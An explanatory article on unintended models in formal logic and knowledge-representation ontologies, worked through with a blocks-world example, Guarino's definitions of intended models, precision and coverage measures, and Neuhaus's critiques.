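# Why formal specifications admit unintended models

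## Theories, models and what the author meant

A formal specification is a description in a language with exact rules of grammar and meaning, usually some form of mathematical logic. Software engineers write specifications to define what a program should do. Mathematicians write axioms for numbers or for geometry, and researchers in knowledge representation, a branch of artificial intelligence, write down facts about some part of the world so that a program can draw conclusions from them. The author has certain situations in mind and writes sentences that are true of them. Usually the same sentences are also true of other situations, which logicians call unintended models, including some that the author would reject.

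Geometers made deliberate use of such models in the nineteenth century. They found structures in which Euclid's other assumptions hold but his parallel postulate fails, which showed that the postulate does not follow from those assumptions. David Hilbert published constructions of this kind in 1899. By then, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory*, geometry had generally changed from the study of space to the study of whatever satisfies certain axioms, in which "point" and "line" were only symbols. This was a gain for geometers, but it is less welcome to someone who writes axioms to describe one particular thing, such as a warehouse or a payment system, because the words in those axioms are just as open to reinterpretation.

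### The basic notions, in blocks

Two toy blocks and a table are enough to show how a formal specification admits unintended models. Blocks are a stock example in the field. Guarino (1998) uses them in *Formal Ontology and Information Systems* to explain what an author means by a word like "above".

The *signature* of a formal language is its set of non-logical symbols, whose meaning the logic does not fix. Here they are Block and Table, which each apply to one object, and On, which relates two. The logical symbols, such as → ("if … then"), ¬ ("not") and ∀ ("for every"), keep the same meaning wherever they occur. This example uses first-order logic, the standard kind, in which "every" and "some" range over objects, not sets of objects.

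A *structure* is a set of objects, called the domain, together with relations on them. The domain here contains two blocks, a and b, and a table, t. (The three letters are labels for talking about the objects. The signature itself contains no names.)

An *interpretation* assigns something in the structure to each symbol of the signature. Block gets the set {a, b}, Table gets the set {t}, and On gets a set of ordered pairs, where the pair (a, b) means that a stands directly on b. First-order logic takes no other aspect of meaning into account. Brachman and Levesque's *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* gives the example of a predicate DemocraticCountry, whose meaning under an interpretation is just the set of countries it applies to. Free elections and majority rule are not part of that meaning. Since the interpretation works like a set of labels on the structure, logicians often treat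 the two as one and speak only of a structure.

The author of the example means to allow three states:

- both blocks on the table, so that On holds of (a, t) and (b, t);
- a on b and b on the table, so that On holds of (a, b) and (b, t);
- b on a and a on the table, so that On holds of (b, a) and (a, t).

A *theory* is a set of sentences, its axioms. Suppose the author begins with two:

1. ∀x∀y (On(x, y) → Block(x)): only blocks are on things.
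2. ∀x (Block(x) → ¬Table(x)): no block is a table.

A structure *satisfies* a sentence when the sentence is true under the interpretation. All three states satisfy the first axiom, because in each the first member of every pair in On is a block. A *model* of a theory is a structure, with its interpretation, that satisfies every axiom, so all three states are models of this theory. Engineers and economists use "model" to mean a description of something, but a logician would call that description a theory and use "model" for the thing that fits it.

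A theory *entails* a sentence when the sentence is true in every model of the theory, including models the author never considered. The two axioms entail that no table is on anything, because if a table were on something, it would be a block by the first axiom, and the second axiom rules that out.

Two structures are *isomorphic* when their objects can be paired one to one so that all the relations match. For example, suppose a structure has the numbers 0, 1 and 2 as its domain, Table applies to 0, Block applies to 1 and 2, and On holds of (1, 2) and (2, 0). This structure is isomorphic to the tower with a on top, because a can be paired with 1, b with 2 and t with 0. Isomorphic structures satisfy exactly the same sentences, so no axiom can admit one and exclude the other. Swapping a and b shows that the two towers are also isomorphic to each other, so an author who cared which block was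 on top would have to add names to the signature.

### An unintended model

In another interpretation, the three objects are the same, Block applies to a and b, Table applies to t, and On holds of exactly two pairs, (a, b) and (b, a). The two blocks stand on each other, and nothing is on the table.

The first axiom applies to every ordered pair of objects, and three objects give nine pairs. Seven of these are not in On, so the "if" part of the axiom is false for them and the conditional is true. For the other two, (a, b) and (b, a), the axiom requires a and b respectively to be blocks, and both are. The second axiom also holds, since nothing in the structure is both a block and a table. The loop is therefore a model of the theory. It is not a relabelled version of an intended state, because all three of those have something on the table and the loop does not.

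A specification can easily allow two blocks to rest on each other. Anyone who has handled blocks knows this is impossible, so the author doesn't think of the arrangement and never writes down a rule to exclude it.

### Too much and too little

The models of a theory and the structures its author intended are two sets of structures for the same signature, and ideally they coincide. An *unintended model* satisfies the axioms but is not one of the intended structures. An *omitted model* is an intended structure that the axioms wrongly exclude. Guizzardi (2021), in *Applied Ontology & Conceptual Modeling*, draws the same two sets and calls a description under-constrained if it admits unintended models and over-constrained if it excludes intended ones.

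A theory can have several models without being faulty. The blocks theory is meant to allow all three states, and a theory that allowed only one of them would be wrong. Nilsson (1987), in *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*, describes designers who deliberately leave open whether a block is blue or green. In his view, designers can stop adding sentences once the differences between the remaining models do not matter for the machine's purposes, even if many models remain. He also observes that designers often change their idea of the intended interpretation while writing the sentences. The set of intended models may therefore be vague, and it can change as the theory is written.

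The obvious cure for an unintended model is another axiom. Write Mod(T) for the set of all models of a theory T. A model of T with a further sentence φ has to satisfy everything in T and φ besides, so

Mod(T ∪ {φ}) = Mod(T) ∩ Mod(φ) ⊆ Mod(T).

Adding an axiom to T can therefore remove models but cannot add any. It removes none exactly when T already entails the axiom. For example, the two axioms above already entail "no table is on anything", so adding that sentence removes no models.

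One candidate for getting rid of the loop is "if x is on y, then y is not on x". Another is "things are only on tables", which an author might write while thinking of the first of the three states.

| Structure | On holds of | Only blocks are on things | If x is on y, y is not on x | Things are only on tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both blocks on the table | (a, t), (b, t) | true | true | true |
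| a on b on the table | (a, b), (b, t) | true | true | false |
| b on a on the table | (b, a), (a, t) | true | true | false |
| The loop | (a, b), (b, a) | true | false | false |

Both candidate axioms rule out the loop, but "things are only on tables" also rules out two of the three intended states. Adding more axioms cannot restore them, so the author has to weaken or delete this one. Even with this axiom, the theory still admits the structure in which On holds of nothing and both blocks hang in the air, so it now has both omitted models and unintended models.

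A theory with unintended models can fail to entail something its author takes for granted. In all three intended states some block is on a table, but the original two axioms do not entail this, because the loop is a counterexample. A program that reasons from them will therefore not reach that conclusion. A theory that omits intended models can entail something false. The theory with "things are only on tables" entails that no block is ever on a block, which is false in two of the three intended states. Brachman and Levesque call reasoning by entailment safe because, if the premises are true in whatever interpretation the user has in mind, everything they entail is true there as well. This guarantee depends entirely on the premises being true in that interpretation. Guarino builds the condition into his definition, which says that a theory approximates what its author has in mind only if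 its models include all the intended ones. Nilsson is more cautious about whether designers meet the condition. He writes that the actual world might not be among the models at all, and that strictly one should speak of the machine's beliefs rather than its knowledge.

### Why a formal language does not remove the problem

Stating axioms precisely settles what follows from them, but not whether they are the right axioms. In *Formal Theory Building Using Automated Reasoning Tools*, Kamps translated into first-order logic a theory of organizations that the sociologist Hage had published in 1965 as seven axioms and 21 theorems, all in plain English. Only three of the theorems followed from the axioms. One that did not follow was the claim that more centralized organizations are more stratified, meaning that income and prestige differ more between jobs. Hage had derived it from two axioms, that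 more centralization brings more production and that more stratification brings more production. A program that searches for small models found pairs of organizations that satisfied both axioms and differed in centralization and production, but were equal in stratification.

The formal version showed exactly where the gap was. Kamps lists three ways to respond: drop the theorem, weaken it, or declare the counterexamples unintended models and strengthen the axioms to exclude them. The seven sentences give no basis for choosing among these, because the choice depends on what Hage thought organizations were like.

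The author also cannot give the intended interpretation to a machine. It may involve infinite sets of real things, as Brachman and Levesque point out, and a computer has access only to the sentences. Descriptive symbol names don't help the computer either. Nilsson remarks that a designer who writes "all boxes are green" with the predicates Box and Green could just as well have named them G011 and G023.

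### Four sources of the gap

Unintended models have four sources, and they need different remedies: missing axioms, missing vocabulary, the limits of the logic, and reference.

The theory allows the loop because the author left out an axiom forbidding it, although the signature has all the symbols needed to state one. Kamps describes the same problem with time instead of blocks. An author writing about change in organizations is unlikely to state that "before" is transitive, so the formal theory may have a model in which one moment comes before a second, the second before a third, and the third before the first. Such a model is easy to rule out once someone notices it.

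When a signature lacks the necessary vocabulary, an author cannot exclude an unintended case by adding a sentence. The blocks signature has no symbol for location, so a block in the middle of the table and a block half over its edge give the same structure, even if the author meant to allow only the first. Guarino suggests adding locations to the domain and deriving On from them. Axioms can then distinguish more cases, but the theory becomes larger and harder to reason with.

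When domains can be infinite, first-order logic cannot express some of the requirements an author may intend. If towers can have any height, the author would want every tower to reach the table after finitely many blocks, but no set of first-order sentences over this signature, however large, captures that requirement. Similarly, the real numbers contain no infinitesimals, which are numbers greater than zero but smaller than every fraction 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. First-order logic cannot express their absence, and the logician Abraham Robinson built a structure that satisfies all the same first-order sentences as the real numbers but contains infinitesimals.

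Even when a theory completely fixes the pattern of relations, it does not fix what its words refer to. The tower of numbers satisfies every sentence that the tower of blocks satisfies, and nothing in the axioms ties the word Block to blocks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the geometer Moritz Pasch insisted in 1882 that the axioms of geometry give relations between concepts such as "point" and "line" but not the meanings of those words. The numbers are as good a model as the blocks for a mathematician who cares only about the pattern, but they are useless to someone who wants a robot to pick up the top block.

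## How knowledge representation defines an intended model

For two blocks and a table, an author can list the intended structures. But the list doesn't explain what makes them the right ones, and for most subjects nobody could write out such a list. Researchers in knowledge representation have looked for a general definition of an intended model because they want programs from different teams to use the same words in the same way. They call a theory that serves this purpose an *ontology*. It consists of a vocabulary and axioms that narrow down what the words can mean.

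In 1992 the computer scientist Tom Gruber defined an ontology as "a specification of a conceptualization". He took the term "conceptualization" from a 1987 textbook by Michael Genesereth and Nils Nilsson, who use it for a structure ⟨D, R⟩, where the domain D contains anything the author wants to talk about and R is a set of relations on D. If block a stands on block b, and b stands on table t, then D is {a, b, t}, and R contains the set of blocks {a, b}, the set of tables {t} and the set of pairs {(a, b), (b, t)}.

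Guarino objects that these relations record a single arrangement of the blocks. If someone lifts a off b and puts it on the table, the set of pairs becomes {(a, t), (b, t)}, so under the textbook's definition the conceptualization has changed. But the person who moved the block still means the same thing by "on". That meaning determines which pairs the word applies to in any arrangement, including ones that never occur.

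### From possible worlds to intended models

Guarino's own 1998 definitions therefore start with *possible worlds*. A possible world is a complete state of affairs for the objects in D, and W is the set of all such worlds. Real blocks can stand on a table in countless positions, but suppose for simplicity that there are only four worlds, two of which differ only in the distance between the blocks.

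| World | Arrangement | *block* | *table* | *on* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | both blocks on the table, touching | {a, b} | {t} | {(a, t), (b, t)} |
| w₂ | both blocks on the table, far apart | {a, b} | {t} | {(a, t), (b, t)} |
| w₃ | a on b on the table | {a, b} | {t} | {(a, b), (b, t)} |
| w₄ | b on a on the table | {a, b} | {t} | {(b, a), (a, t)} |

Each of the last three columns is what Guarino calls a *conceptual relation*: a function that takes a world and returns the set of things to which the concept applies there. For a relation with n places, he writes

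ρ : W → 2^(Dⁿ),

where 2^(Dⁿ) is the set of all sets of n-tuples of objects from D. The function *on* is the whole last column. It stays the same when someone moves a block, because moving a block only leads from one row to another.

Guarino acknowledges a weakness in treating concepts this way. "Triangle" and "trilateral" apply to the same figures in every possible world, so they count as a single concept, even though one word is about angles and the other about sides.

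A *conceptualization* is then a triple C = ⟨D, W, ℜ⟩, where ℜ is a set of conceptual relations, here *block*, *table* and *on*. Each row of the table gives one ordinary structure, consisting of the same three objects and the relations that hold in that world.

An *ontological commitment* connects a language to a conceptualization. It is a pair K = ⟨C, ℑ⟩, where the function ℑ assigns an object in D to each name and a conceptual relation to each predicate. In the example, ℑ assigns the functions *on*, *block* and *table* to the predicates On, Block and Table. An Italian author could assign the same functions to Sopra, Blocco and Tavolo, and would then write a different ontology for the same conceptualization.

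An ordinary interpretation I assigns plain sets to predicates instead of functions. A model counts as an *intended model* according to K if its domain is D and its interpretation meets two conditions:

- I(c) = ℑ(c) for every name c;
- there is a world w in W such that I(p) = ℑ(p)(w) for every predicate p.

An intended model has to match one row of the table. The loop, in which a is on b and b is on a, matches none of them, so it is an unintended model. It is missing from the table because the author left it out of W, and the rest of the construction depends on that choice. The definition does not explain why the loop is impossible.

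The word order in the second condition matters because all the predicates must take their sets from the same world. Guarino got this wrong in the 1998 proceedings and later corrected it. Suppose a predicate Clear applies to blocks with nothing on them. In w₃ only a is clear, and in w₄ only b is. If the predicates could take their sets from different worlds, a structure with On from w₃ and Clear from w₄ would count as intended, even though in that structure a stands on b and b has nothing on it.

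Guarino revised the definitions in 2009 with Daniel Oberle and Steffen Staab, and *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) reproduces the new version. A possible world is now a maximal *observable* state of affairs, meaning one assignment of values to all the variables that an observer of the system could record. The 2009 test for an intended model consists of only the two conditions above. The 1998 test also required the whole structure, including any relations for which the language has no symbol, to be one of those supplied by the conceptualization. Dropping that requirement does not change which sentences are true, because the truth of a sentence depends only on the domain and on what its symbols stand for.

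### What the axioms miss and what the models miss

On this account, an ontology is a set of axioms whose models approximate the intended models. Guarino concludes that it can specify a conceptualization only very indirectly, because information is lost at two stages.

Some information is lost when the intended models are described with axioms. The two axioms of the blocks theory, for example, admit the loop as well as the three intended structures. Guarino thinks this is normal, since finding the right axioms is difficult and not always worth the trouble.

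The rest of the information is lost earlier, between the conceptualization and its intended models. Worlds w₁ and w₂ differ, but they give the same structure because no relation in the example records distance. Four worlds therefore yield only three intended models, and nobody could tell from the models that there were four worlds.

The models also do not show which structure belongs to which world. A confused speaker might use On for a different function, *on′*, which agrees with *on* when both blocks are on the table but swaps the two towers, returning {(b, a), (a, t)} in w₃ and {(a, b), (b, t)} in w₄. This speaker would report that b is on a when a is on b. Yet both speakers have the same intended models, because the same three structures occur in both columns, only in different rows. Even axioms that excluded every unintended model would leave the disagreement undetected. Guarino therefore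 calls the set of intended models a weak characterization of a conceptualization, one that excludes some absurd interpretations without describing what the words mean.

Both kinds of loss cause trouble when engineers connect two systems. Suppose one author uses the blocks vocabulary for a game in which blocks always lie side by side, and another uses it for a game in which they always form a tower. Both might write the same two axioms. Their theories would then be identical, although the two authors have no intended structure in common. For this reason Guarino advises against joining systems by looking for overlap between their local ontologies. He prefers that large communities agree on one general ontology of things like space, time and objects, and define their special terms within it. That general ontology would still be a set of axioms with gaps of its own, so the benefit depends on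 how carefully people write it.

### Getting closer, and what it costs

Adding axioms reduces only the loss between intended models and axioms. To reduce the other loss, an author has to enlarge the domain and the set of conceptual relations to record what distinguishes one world from another. For example, if the domain includes locations, the structures for w₁ and w₂ differ because the blocks are in different places.

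Guarino argues that if every model carries enough information to identify its world, the conceptualization can be recovered from the set of intended models, and an ontology with exactly those models would be "perfect". The argument assumes that readers already understand the symbols for locations. A speaker who mixed up w₃ and w₄ when interpreting both the location symbols and On would again have the same intended models as everyone else.

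Guarino also suggests modal logic, which adds operators for "necessarily" and "possibly" and so allows axioms about several worlds at once. An author may want to require that any block standing on something could stand on a table instead. An ordinary model contains only one arrangement, so the original language has no way to express this. With ◇ for "possibly", the axiom is

∀x∀y (On(x, y) → ◇∃z (Table(z) ∧ On(x, z))).

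The same requirement fits into ordinary first-order logic if worlds become objects in the domain and On gets a third place for the world in which it holds:

∀x∀y∀w (On(x, y, w) → ∃v∃z (Table(z) ∧ On(x, z, v))).

All of these changes make an ontology harder to develop and reason with, because they add axioms and make the language more expressive. Guarino therefore expects two kinds of ontology to coexist. People would occasionally consult a detailed reference ontology, for example to settle whether they mean the same thing by a word. A working system would use a short ontology, with few axioms in a simple language. It would run faster, but its users would have to agree beforehand on what the words mean, because the axioms would leave some of that meaning out.

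### Precision and coverage

If authors are to choose between a detailed ontology and a short one, it would help to have a measure of how closely each fits. Guarino (2004), in *Toward a Formal Evaluation of Ontology Quality*, argued that the quality measures of software engineering do not work for ontologies. His work on evaluation compares the two sets of models directly. Write Int(K) for the intended models and Mod(T) for the models of the theory, and let vertical bars stand for the number of members in a set. Then

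precision = |Int(K) ∩ Mod(T)| / |Mod(T)|

coverage = |Int(K) ∩ Mod(T)| / |Int(K)|.

Admitting unintended models lowers a theory's precision, and excluding intended ones lowers its coverage. The axiom "things are only on tables" admits only one of the three intended structures, so any theory that contains it has a coverage of at most 1/3. A theory with no axioms has a coverage of 1 because every structure is a model of it, so neither measure is very informative without the other.

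The ratios make sense only for finite sets, and a consistent first-order theory never has a finite number of models unless someone fixes the domain in advance. Replacing block a with a different object gives a new model, and there are infinitely many such replacements. Counting isomorphic models as one doesn't help, because the blocks theory also has models with three blocks, four blocks and so on. Dividing one infinite number by another gives no definite result. The sizes of the sets also don't show whether a theory has improved. The axiom "if x is on y, then y is not on x" removes infinitely many unintended models, but infinitely many remain, such as those in which three blocks stand on one another in a circle.

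A fixed finite domain and a finite vocabulary allow only finitely many structures, so the ratios are ordinary fractions. Their values still depend on whether one counts isomorphic structures separately. The two towers are isomorphic, so counting them as one reduces the number of intended structures from three to two and raises the coverage in the example from 1/3 to 1/2. These ratios are useful for comparing theories over the same domain with the same way of counting, but they do not measure a theory's fit in general.

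An exact match is also impossible for a more basic reason. If Block applied to b and t and Table applied to a, with the pairs in On changed to match, the result would be isomorphic to an intended structure, so any axiom that excluded it would also exclude that intended structure. Yet it is not an intended model under Guarino's definition, since a is not a table in any world. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller allow for this when they describe an ideal ontology as one whose models coincide with the intended ones "modulo isomorphism", meaning that isomorphic structures count as the same.

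### Neuhaus's objections

Neuhaus's *On the Definition of ‘Ontology’* (2017) gives six arguments against the 2009 definition, which he had long considered the best available. One concerns the requirement that an ontology's models approximate the intended models "as well as possible". Suppose an author finds during debugging that a theory lacks an axiom, and adds it. The new theory approximates the intended models better, so the old one did not approximate them as well as possible and, by the definition, was never an ontology. Hardly any existing ontology would meet this requirement. For example, someone could still add axioms to many areas of the Gene Ontology, a large vocabulary for biology.

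Neuhaus believes that the requirement is absent from Guarino's earlier papers, but the 1998 paper has the phrase "as best as possible" in the corresponding place. That paper's other test is that the models include all the intended ones, which a theory with no axioms passes for any subject. A usable definition would need a standard between the best possible theory and the empty one, and neither version provides it. The words "designed so that" could also be read as describing the author's aim, without requiring success. On that reading Neuhaus's example poses no problem, but a very bad theory can be an ontology as long as its author had that aim.

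His objection to the fixed domain is harder to answer. In the 2009 definition, as in the 1998 one, every intended model has the same domain D. Neuhaus imagines an ontology of subway systems, whose domain must include every possible passenger, train and station. Suppose D has 314,159,265,359 members. The sentence "there are exactly 314,159,265,359 things" is true in every intended model, so an author who wants the best approximation ought to add it as an axiom. An author who could not work out the exact number should still state that there are at least 7.5 billion things, since everyone alive in 2017 might have taken the subway.

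Nobody who writes a subway ontology means this. The blocks example has the same defect on a smaller scale. All its intended models contain exactly three objects, so a tower of three blocks is unintended, even if the author understands "on" to cover towers of any height. The natural fix is to let the domain vary between intended models, so that the number of objects is part of the author's intent only when the author cares about it.

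Neuhaus also points out that most ontologies are written in the Web Ontology Language (OWL) rather than first-order logic, and that OWL models have a different form. A model in OWL 2 DL, the main version, has ten components, including two separate domains. The definition allows only first-order structures as intended models, so the set of intended models for any OWL ontology is empty. The best approximation to that set is a contradictory theory, which has no models either. One could write a parallel definition for OWL, with its own kind of conceptualization. But conceptualizations would then depend on the choice of language, and in Guarino's account speakers of different languages are supposed to share them. This problem seems less serious than the fixed domain, because most of OWL translates into first-order logic, and one could apply the definition to the translation.

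Guarino, Oberle and Staab write that conceptualizations are typically in people's minds. But if a conceptualization is literally a triple ⟨D, W, ℜ⟩, whoever wrote the subway ontology must have in mind every possible passenger and every situation a subway could be in, which is more than any brain could store. Whoever wrote a theory of the natural numbers would have to hold an infinite set in mind.

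One reply is that the triple is only an idealized description of people's ability to tell whether a word applies in new situations. Neuhaus accepts that possible worlds are useful for modelling this ability, and Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call formal conceptualizations fictional objects that help to clarify what an ontology is. But Neuhaus argues that the triple is wrong even as an idealization, because people's concepts are often incomplete. He knows that aspens and birches are different kinds of tree with white bark, but he can't tell them apart in a forest. A function from worlds to sets would determine whether each tree is a birch. His uncertainty is not just about which possible world he is in, because learning the shapes of the leaves would change his concept of a birch without changing the set of birches in each world.

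Large projects raise a further difficulty. Each contributor to the Gene Ontology, for example, knows one part of biology well and others poorly or not at all, so the finished ontology does not match any one contributor's conceptualization.

### Definitions that include the reader

*What is an Ontology?* (Neuhaus 2018) instead defines an ontology as a document made up of a vocabulary, a logical theory, and annotations, which include definitions in ordinary language, comments, examples and pictures. Together these must enable a competent user to work out the *intended interpretation*, which maps the axioms, and the annotations that make claims about the subject, to propositions. Such an interpretation has no fixed domain and works for any logic that has sentences and an entailment relation.

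Neuhaus shows how vocabulary matters by comparing three theories, each with a single axiom. In the first, nothing is both a P and an R; in the second, nothing is both a dog and a German shepherd; and in the third, nothing is both biology and chemistry. Logically, the theories differ only in their symbols. For a reader of English, however, the axiom about dogs is false, the one about the sciences is true, and the one about P and R has no subject, so Neuhaus does not count the first theory as an ontology. Adding the labels "Dog" and "German Shepherd" to P and R would make it one.

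Annotations and axioms can also contradict each other. For example, a comment may describe German shepherds as a breed of dog while an axiom states that no German shepherd is a dog. Neuhaus calls this a mismatch and says that a reasoning program will not detect it, because the axioms are consistent with each other.

The new definition allows for incomplete concepts by letting a conceptualization leave some propositions undecided in a given state of affairs. It also applies to groups. An ontology correctly specifies a group's conceptualizations if none of them makes any of its claims false and each claim is true according to at least one member. A botanist can therefore supply the axioms about birches even if her colleagues could not recognize one, as long as they don't object.

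Unintended models receive much less attention. For Neuhaus, an ontology of some part of reality is correct if everything it asserts is true in every possible state of that part. This only requires that the axioms not exclude any intended model. The two axioms about blocks are true in every possible arrangement, so they form a correct ontology, although they allow two blocks to stand on each other. Neuhaus leaves the question of missing axioms to future work. An author could exclude the loop with a comment such as "no two things are ever on each other", which a human reader would understand, but a program that reasons from the axioms would still treat the loop as possible.

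*Rethinking meaning and ontologies from the perspective of ontological units* (Fabry, Barton and Ethier, 2025) applies the 2009 framework to one term at a time. An *ontological unit* collects the statements about a single term, which has an arbitrary identifier such as OID_02. Whoever writes the unit has one conceptual relation in mind for the identifier. Each statement gives a condition for the term to apply, labelled as necessary, sufficient or both, and as true by virtue of meaning or as a matter of fact. In the paper's example, OID_02 stands for apricots. "A fruit of the tree *Prunus armeniaca*" is a necessary and sufficient condition by virtue of meaning. The statement that apricots contain vitamin A is true as a matter of fact, so it belongs to the unit but not to the part that specifies the meaning.

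To reduce mismatches between comments and axioms, Fabry and colleagues use ordinary-language phrases as class names in the logical vocabulary. A program can then combine these phrases with formal axioms. But it treats each phrase as a single symbol, so it cannot infer from the words "a fruit of the tree" that apricots are fruits. Someone has to state this in a separate axiom.

Fabry and colleagues keep the fixed domain but suggest a variable one for future work. They leave most of Neuhaus's criticisms unanswered because, they say, they use conceptual relations as practical tools and make no claims about the mind. Their main addition to the account of intended models is the reader of the unit, who also forms a conceptual relation. They call the resulting structures the reader's *understood models*. The unit's author wants these to be the same as the intended models in every world, but there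 are too many possible worlds for anyone to check this.

Such a misunderstanding can arise over the word "on". The blocks theory's author means direct contact, so in w₃ the relation holds of (a, b) and (b, t). A reader might think that everything in a tower is on the table and add the pair (a, t). Both versions satisfy the two original axioms and also "if x is on y, then y is not on x", so the author and the reader could accept all three axioms and still disagree about whether a is on the table.

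## What type constraints and other axioms leave open

The author and the reader who disagree about whether a is on the table could settle the matter by adding the axiom that each block is on exactly one thing. The author's version of the tower satisfies this axiom, but the reader's does not, because it puts a on both b and the table. With so few objects, anyone can count how many structures each axiom removes.

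### Two blocks

If the domain is still the two blocks and the table, and Block and Table are interpreted as before, only On can vary. Each of the nine ordered pairs is either in On or not, so On has 2⁹ = 512 possible extensions (sets of pairs). The author intends three of them.

Most authors would start with a *type constraint*, an axiom that says which kinds of object may fill each place of a relation. Here it says that only blocks are on things, and only on blocks or tables:

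∀x∀y (On(x, y) → Block(x) ∧ (Block(y) ∨ Table(y))).

This rules out the three pairs that begin with the table. The other six can still occur in any combination, which leaves 2⁶ = 64 models. The condition on y rules out no pairs, because the domain contains only blocks and a table.

| Axiom added | Models left | Precision (share intended) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 512 | 3/512, or 0.6% |
| a block is on a block or the table | 64 | 3/64, or 5% |
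| nothing is on itself | 16 | 3/16, or 19% |
| no two blocks are on each other | 12 | 3/12, or 25% |
| each block is on exactly one thing | 3 | 3/3, or 100% |

The axiom "Nothing is on itself" rules out two more pairs, (a, a) and (b, b). The next axiom excludes the loop and every other structure that contains both (a, b) and (b, a). Twelve models remain, and the last axiom removes the nine in which some block rests on nothing or on two things.

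The number of models an axiom removes depends on which axioms are already there. If "each block is on exactly one thing" came right after the type constraint, it would cut 64 models to 9. "No two blocks are on each other" removes four models in the table, but would remove only one if it came last.

### Pairs and combinations of pairs

A type constraint permits or forbids each pair separately, so if it permits k pairs, it permits all 2ᵏ combinations of them. The impossible loop combines (a, b), which occurs in one of the two intended towers, with (b, a), which occurs in the other, so a type constraint that permits both towers also permits the loop.

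Finer types would not help. The pairs (a, b), (b, a), (a, t) and (b, t) each occur in some intended state, so any constraint on single pairs that keeps all three intended states must permit all four pairs. At least 16 models then remain, so precision is at most 3/16.

The same thing happens in automated planning, where a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. The program describes each state by a list of simple facts, such as "a is on b". According to Linköping University's *The Forward State Space* (2019), these facts can each be true or false independently, so every combination of them is a state, including some that seem forbidden. A planner that starts from a possible arrangement and has correct descriptions of its actions will never reach the impossible states, but a program that reasons about all models of the axioms can still consider them.

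An axiom of this kind can appear to achieve more than it does. Guizzardi's *On Ontology, ontologies, Conceptualizations, Modeling Languages, and (Meta)Models* describes three individuals, a, b and c, and two possible worlds. All three are persons in both worlds. In one world only a is a father, and in the other both a and b are. His first theory requires only that a person and a father exist, so it admits a model in which c is a father but not a person. He then adds "every father is a person" and concludes that all remaining models are intended.

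Counting the models over his three individuals shows otherwise. Under the first theory, each predicate can apply to any of the seven non-empty sets of individuals, which gives 7 × 7 = 49 models. The new axiom reduces these to 19, but only two of them are intended. In one of the others, c is the only father and the only person. The claim still fails if isomorphic models are counted as one, because the 19 models fall into six kinds and the intended models belong to only two of them. The axiom rules out one combination of properties for each individual and leaves everything else open.

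### A third block

Suppose an author has tested the blocks theory on two blocks, found no fault in it, and now adds a third block, c. None of the axioms refers to the number two. The blocks are cubes of equal size, so at most one block can stand on another. The author intends the theory to allow 13 states: one with all three blocks on the table, six with a tower of two and a single block, and six with a tower of three.

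The theory has 18 models. Each block can be on either of the other two or on the table, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, and the axioms rule out the nine in which two blocks are on each other. Two of the 18 models are circles. In one, a is on b, b is on c and c is on a, and the other runs the opposite way. Both satisfy all the axioms because every block is on exactly one thing and no two blocks are on each other. In three other models, two blocks are on the third.

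| Axiom added | Models left with three blocks | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| none | 65,536 | 13/65,536 |
| a block is on a block or the table | 4,096 | 13/4,096 |
| nothing is on itself | 512 | 13/512 |
| no two blocks are on each other | 216 | 13/216 |
| each block is on exactly one thing | 18 | 13/18 |
| no three blocks stand in a circle | 16 | 13/16 |
| at most one block is on any block | 13 | 13/13 |

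With only two blocks, the last two axioms are true in every model of the theory, since there is no third block to complete a circle or to share a support. No test on two blocks could have shown that they were missing. (If the author allowed two blocks to stand on a wide one, 16 states would be intended, and only the ban on circles would be missing.)

A fourth block makes circles of four possible, so the author would need another axiom, and another for each additional block. The theory's precision is 1 for two blocks and 13/18 for three, so no single figure describes it. An author who used the fixed domain that Neuhaus criticized and chose two blocks would see only the precision of 1.

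### A relation for "above"

A new relation can exclude circles of every length at once. Let Above hold between blocks only, and add three axioms:

- ∀x∀y (On(x, y) ∧ Block(y) → Above(x, y)): a block that is on another is above it;
- ∀x∀y∀z (Above(x, y) ∧ Above(y, z) → Above(x, z)): Above is *transitive*;
- ∀x ¬Above(x, x): Above is *irreflexive*, so nothing is above itself.

In the circle, a is above b, b is above c and c is above a. By transitivity, a is above itself, which the third axiom forbids. The same argument works for a circle of any length, so these axioms also replace "nothing is on itself" and "no two blocks are on each other".

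But each model must also interpret the new symbol. The author means Above to hold only when one block is higher than another in the same tower. The axioms require it to hold in those cases but also allow it to hold in some others. When a and b are both on the table, Above can hold of nothing, of (a, b) or of (b, a). Adding Above therefore increases the number of models of the two-block theory from three to five and lowers its precision from 1 to 3/5.

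With three blocks, and at most one block on any block, the axioms have 61 models, of which 13 are intended. Nineteen have all the blocks on the table, 36 have a tower of two, and six have a tower of three. The axioms fully determine Above only in the last six. On is right in all 61 models, so someone who asks only which block is on which can ignore the unintended models. But a program cannot conclude that a is not above b when both are on the table.

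An MIT axiom file for a puzzle about coloured blocks includes the rule that whatever is above a block is not on the table. According to a comment in the file, the rule enables a key step in proving that the green block is on the yellow one. Adding it to the theory here brings precision for two blocks back to 3/3. For three blocks it leaves 19 models, six of them unintended, so a test on two blocks would again have missed the fault. In one of the unintended models, a stands on b while c stands alone on the table, yet a is above c as well as b. The rule doesn't exclude this model because a is not on the table.

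A better axiom says that a block is above another only if it is directly on it or there is a block in between:

∀x∀z (Above(x, z) → On(x, z) ∨ ∃y (Above(x, y) ∧ Above(y, z))).

If a is above c but not on it, some block y must be below a and above c. The same reasoning then applies to a and y, and to y and c. Since nothing is above itself, no block can appear twice in this chain, so a finite domain runs out of blocks to put in between. Each block in the chain must then stand on the next, so a and c are in the same tower. With this axiom, the theory has exactly 13 models for three blocks, and Above has its intended meaning for every finite number of blocks.

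This works only because Above is irreflexive. In *Blocks World*, a question on a philosophy forum, Rayan (2018) presents an exercise in which a is on b, b is on c, and nothing else is on anything. The exercise defines "above" by a sentence like the last axiom, but with "if and only if" in place of "only if". Rayan expected "c is above a" to contradict this, but the answer key correctly said that it was consistent. If "above" holds of all nine pairs of blocks, including each block with itself, the defining sentence is true because there is always a block "in between". More than one relation can satisfy the sentence because "above" occurs on both sides of it. Irreflexivity rules out this interpretation, because a is above c, and if c were also above a, then a would be above itself.

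Cook and Liu, in *A Complete Axiomatization for Blocks World*, instead reduce the vocabulary. Their domain contains only blocks, and their only relation is "above". They define a block as being on another if it is above that block with no block in between, and as being on the table if it is above no block. Since "on" is an abbreviation, the interpretation of "above" determines the interpretation of "on" in every model.

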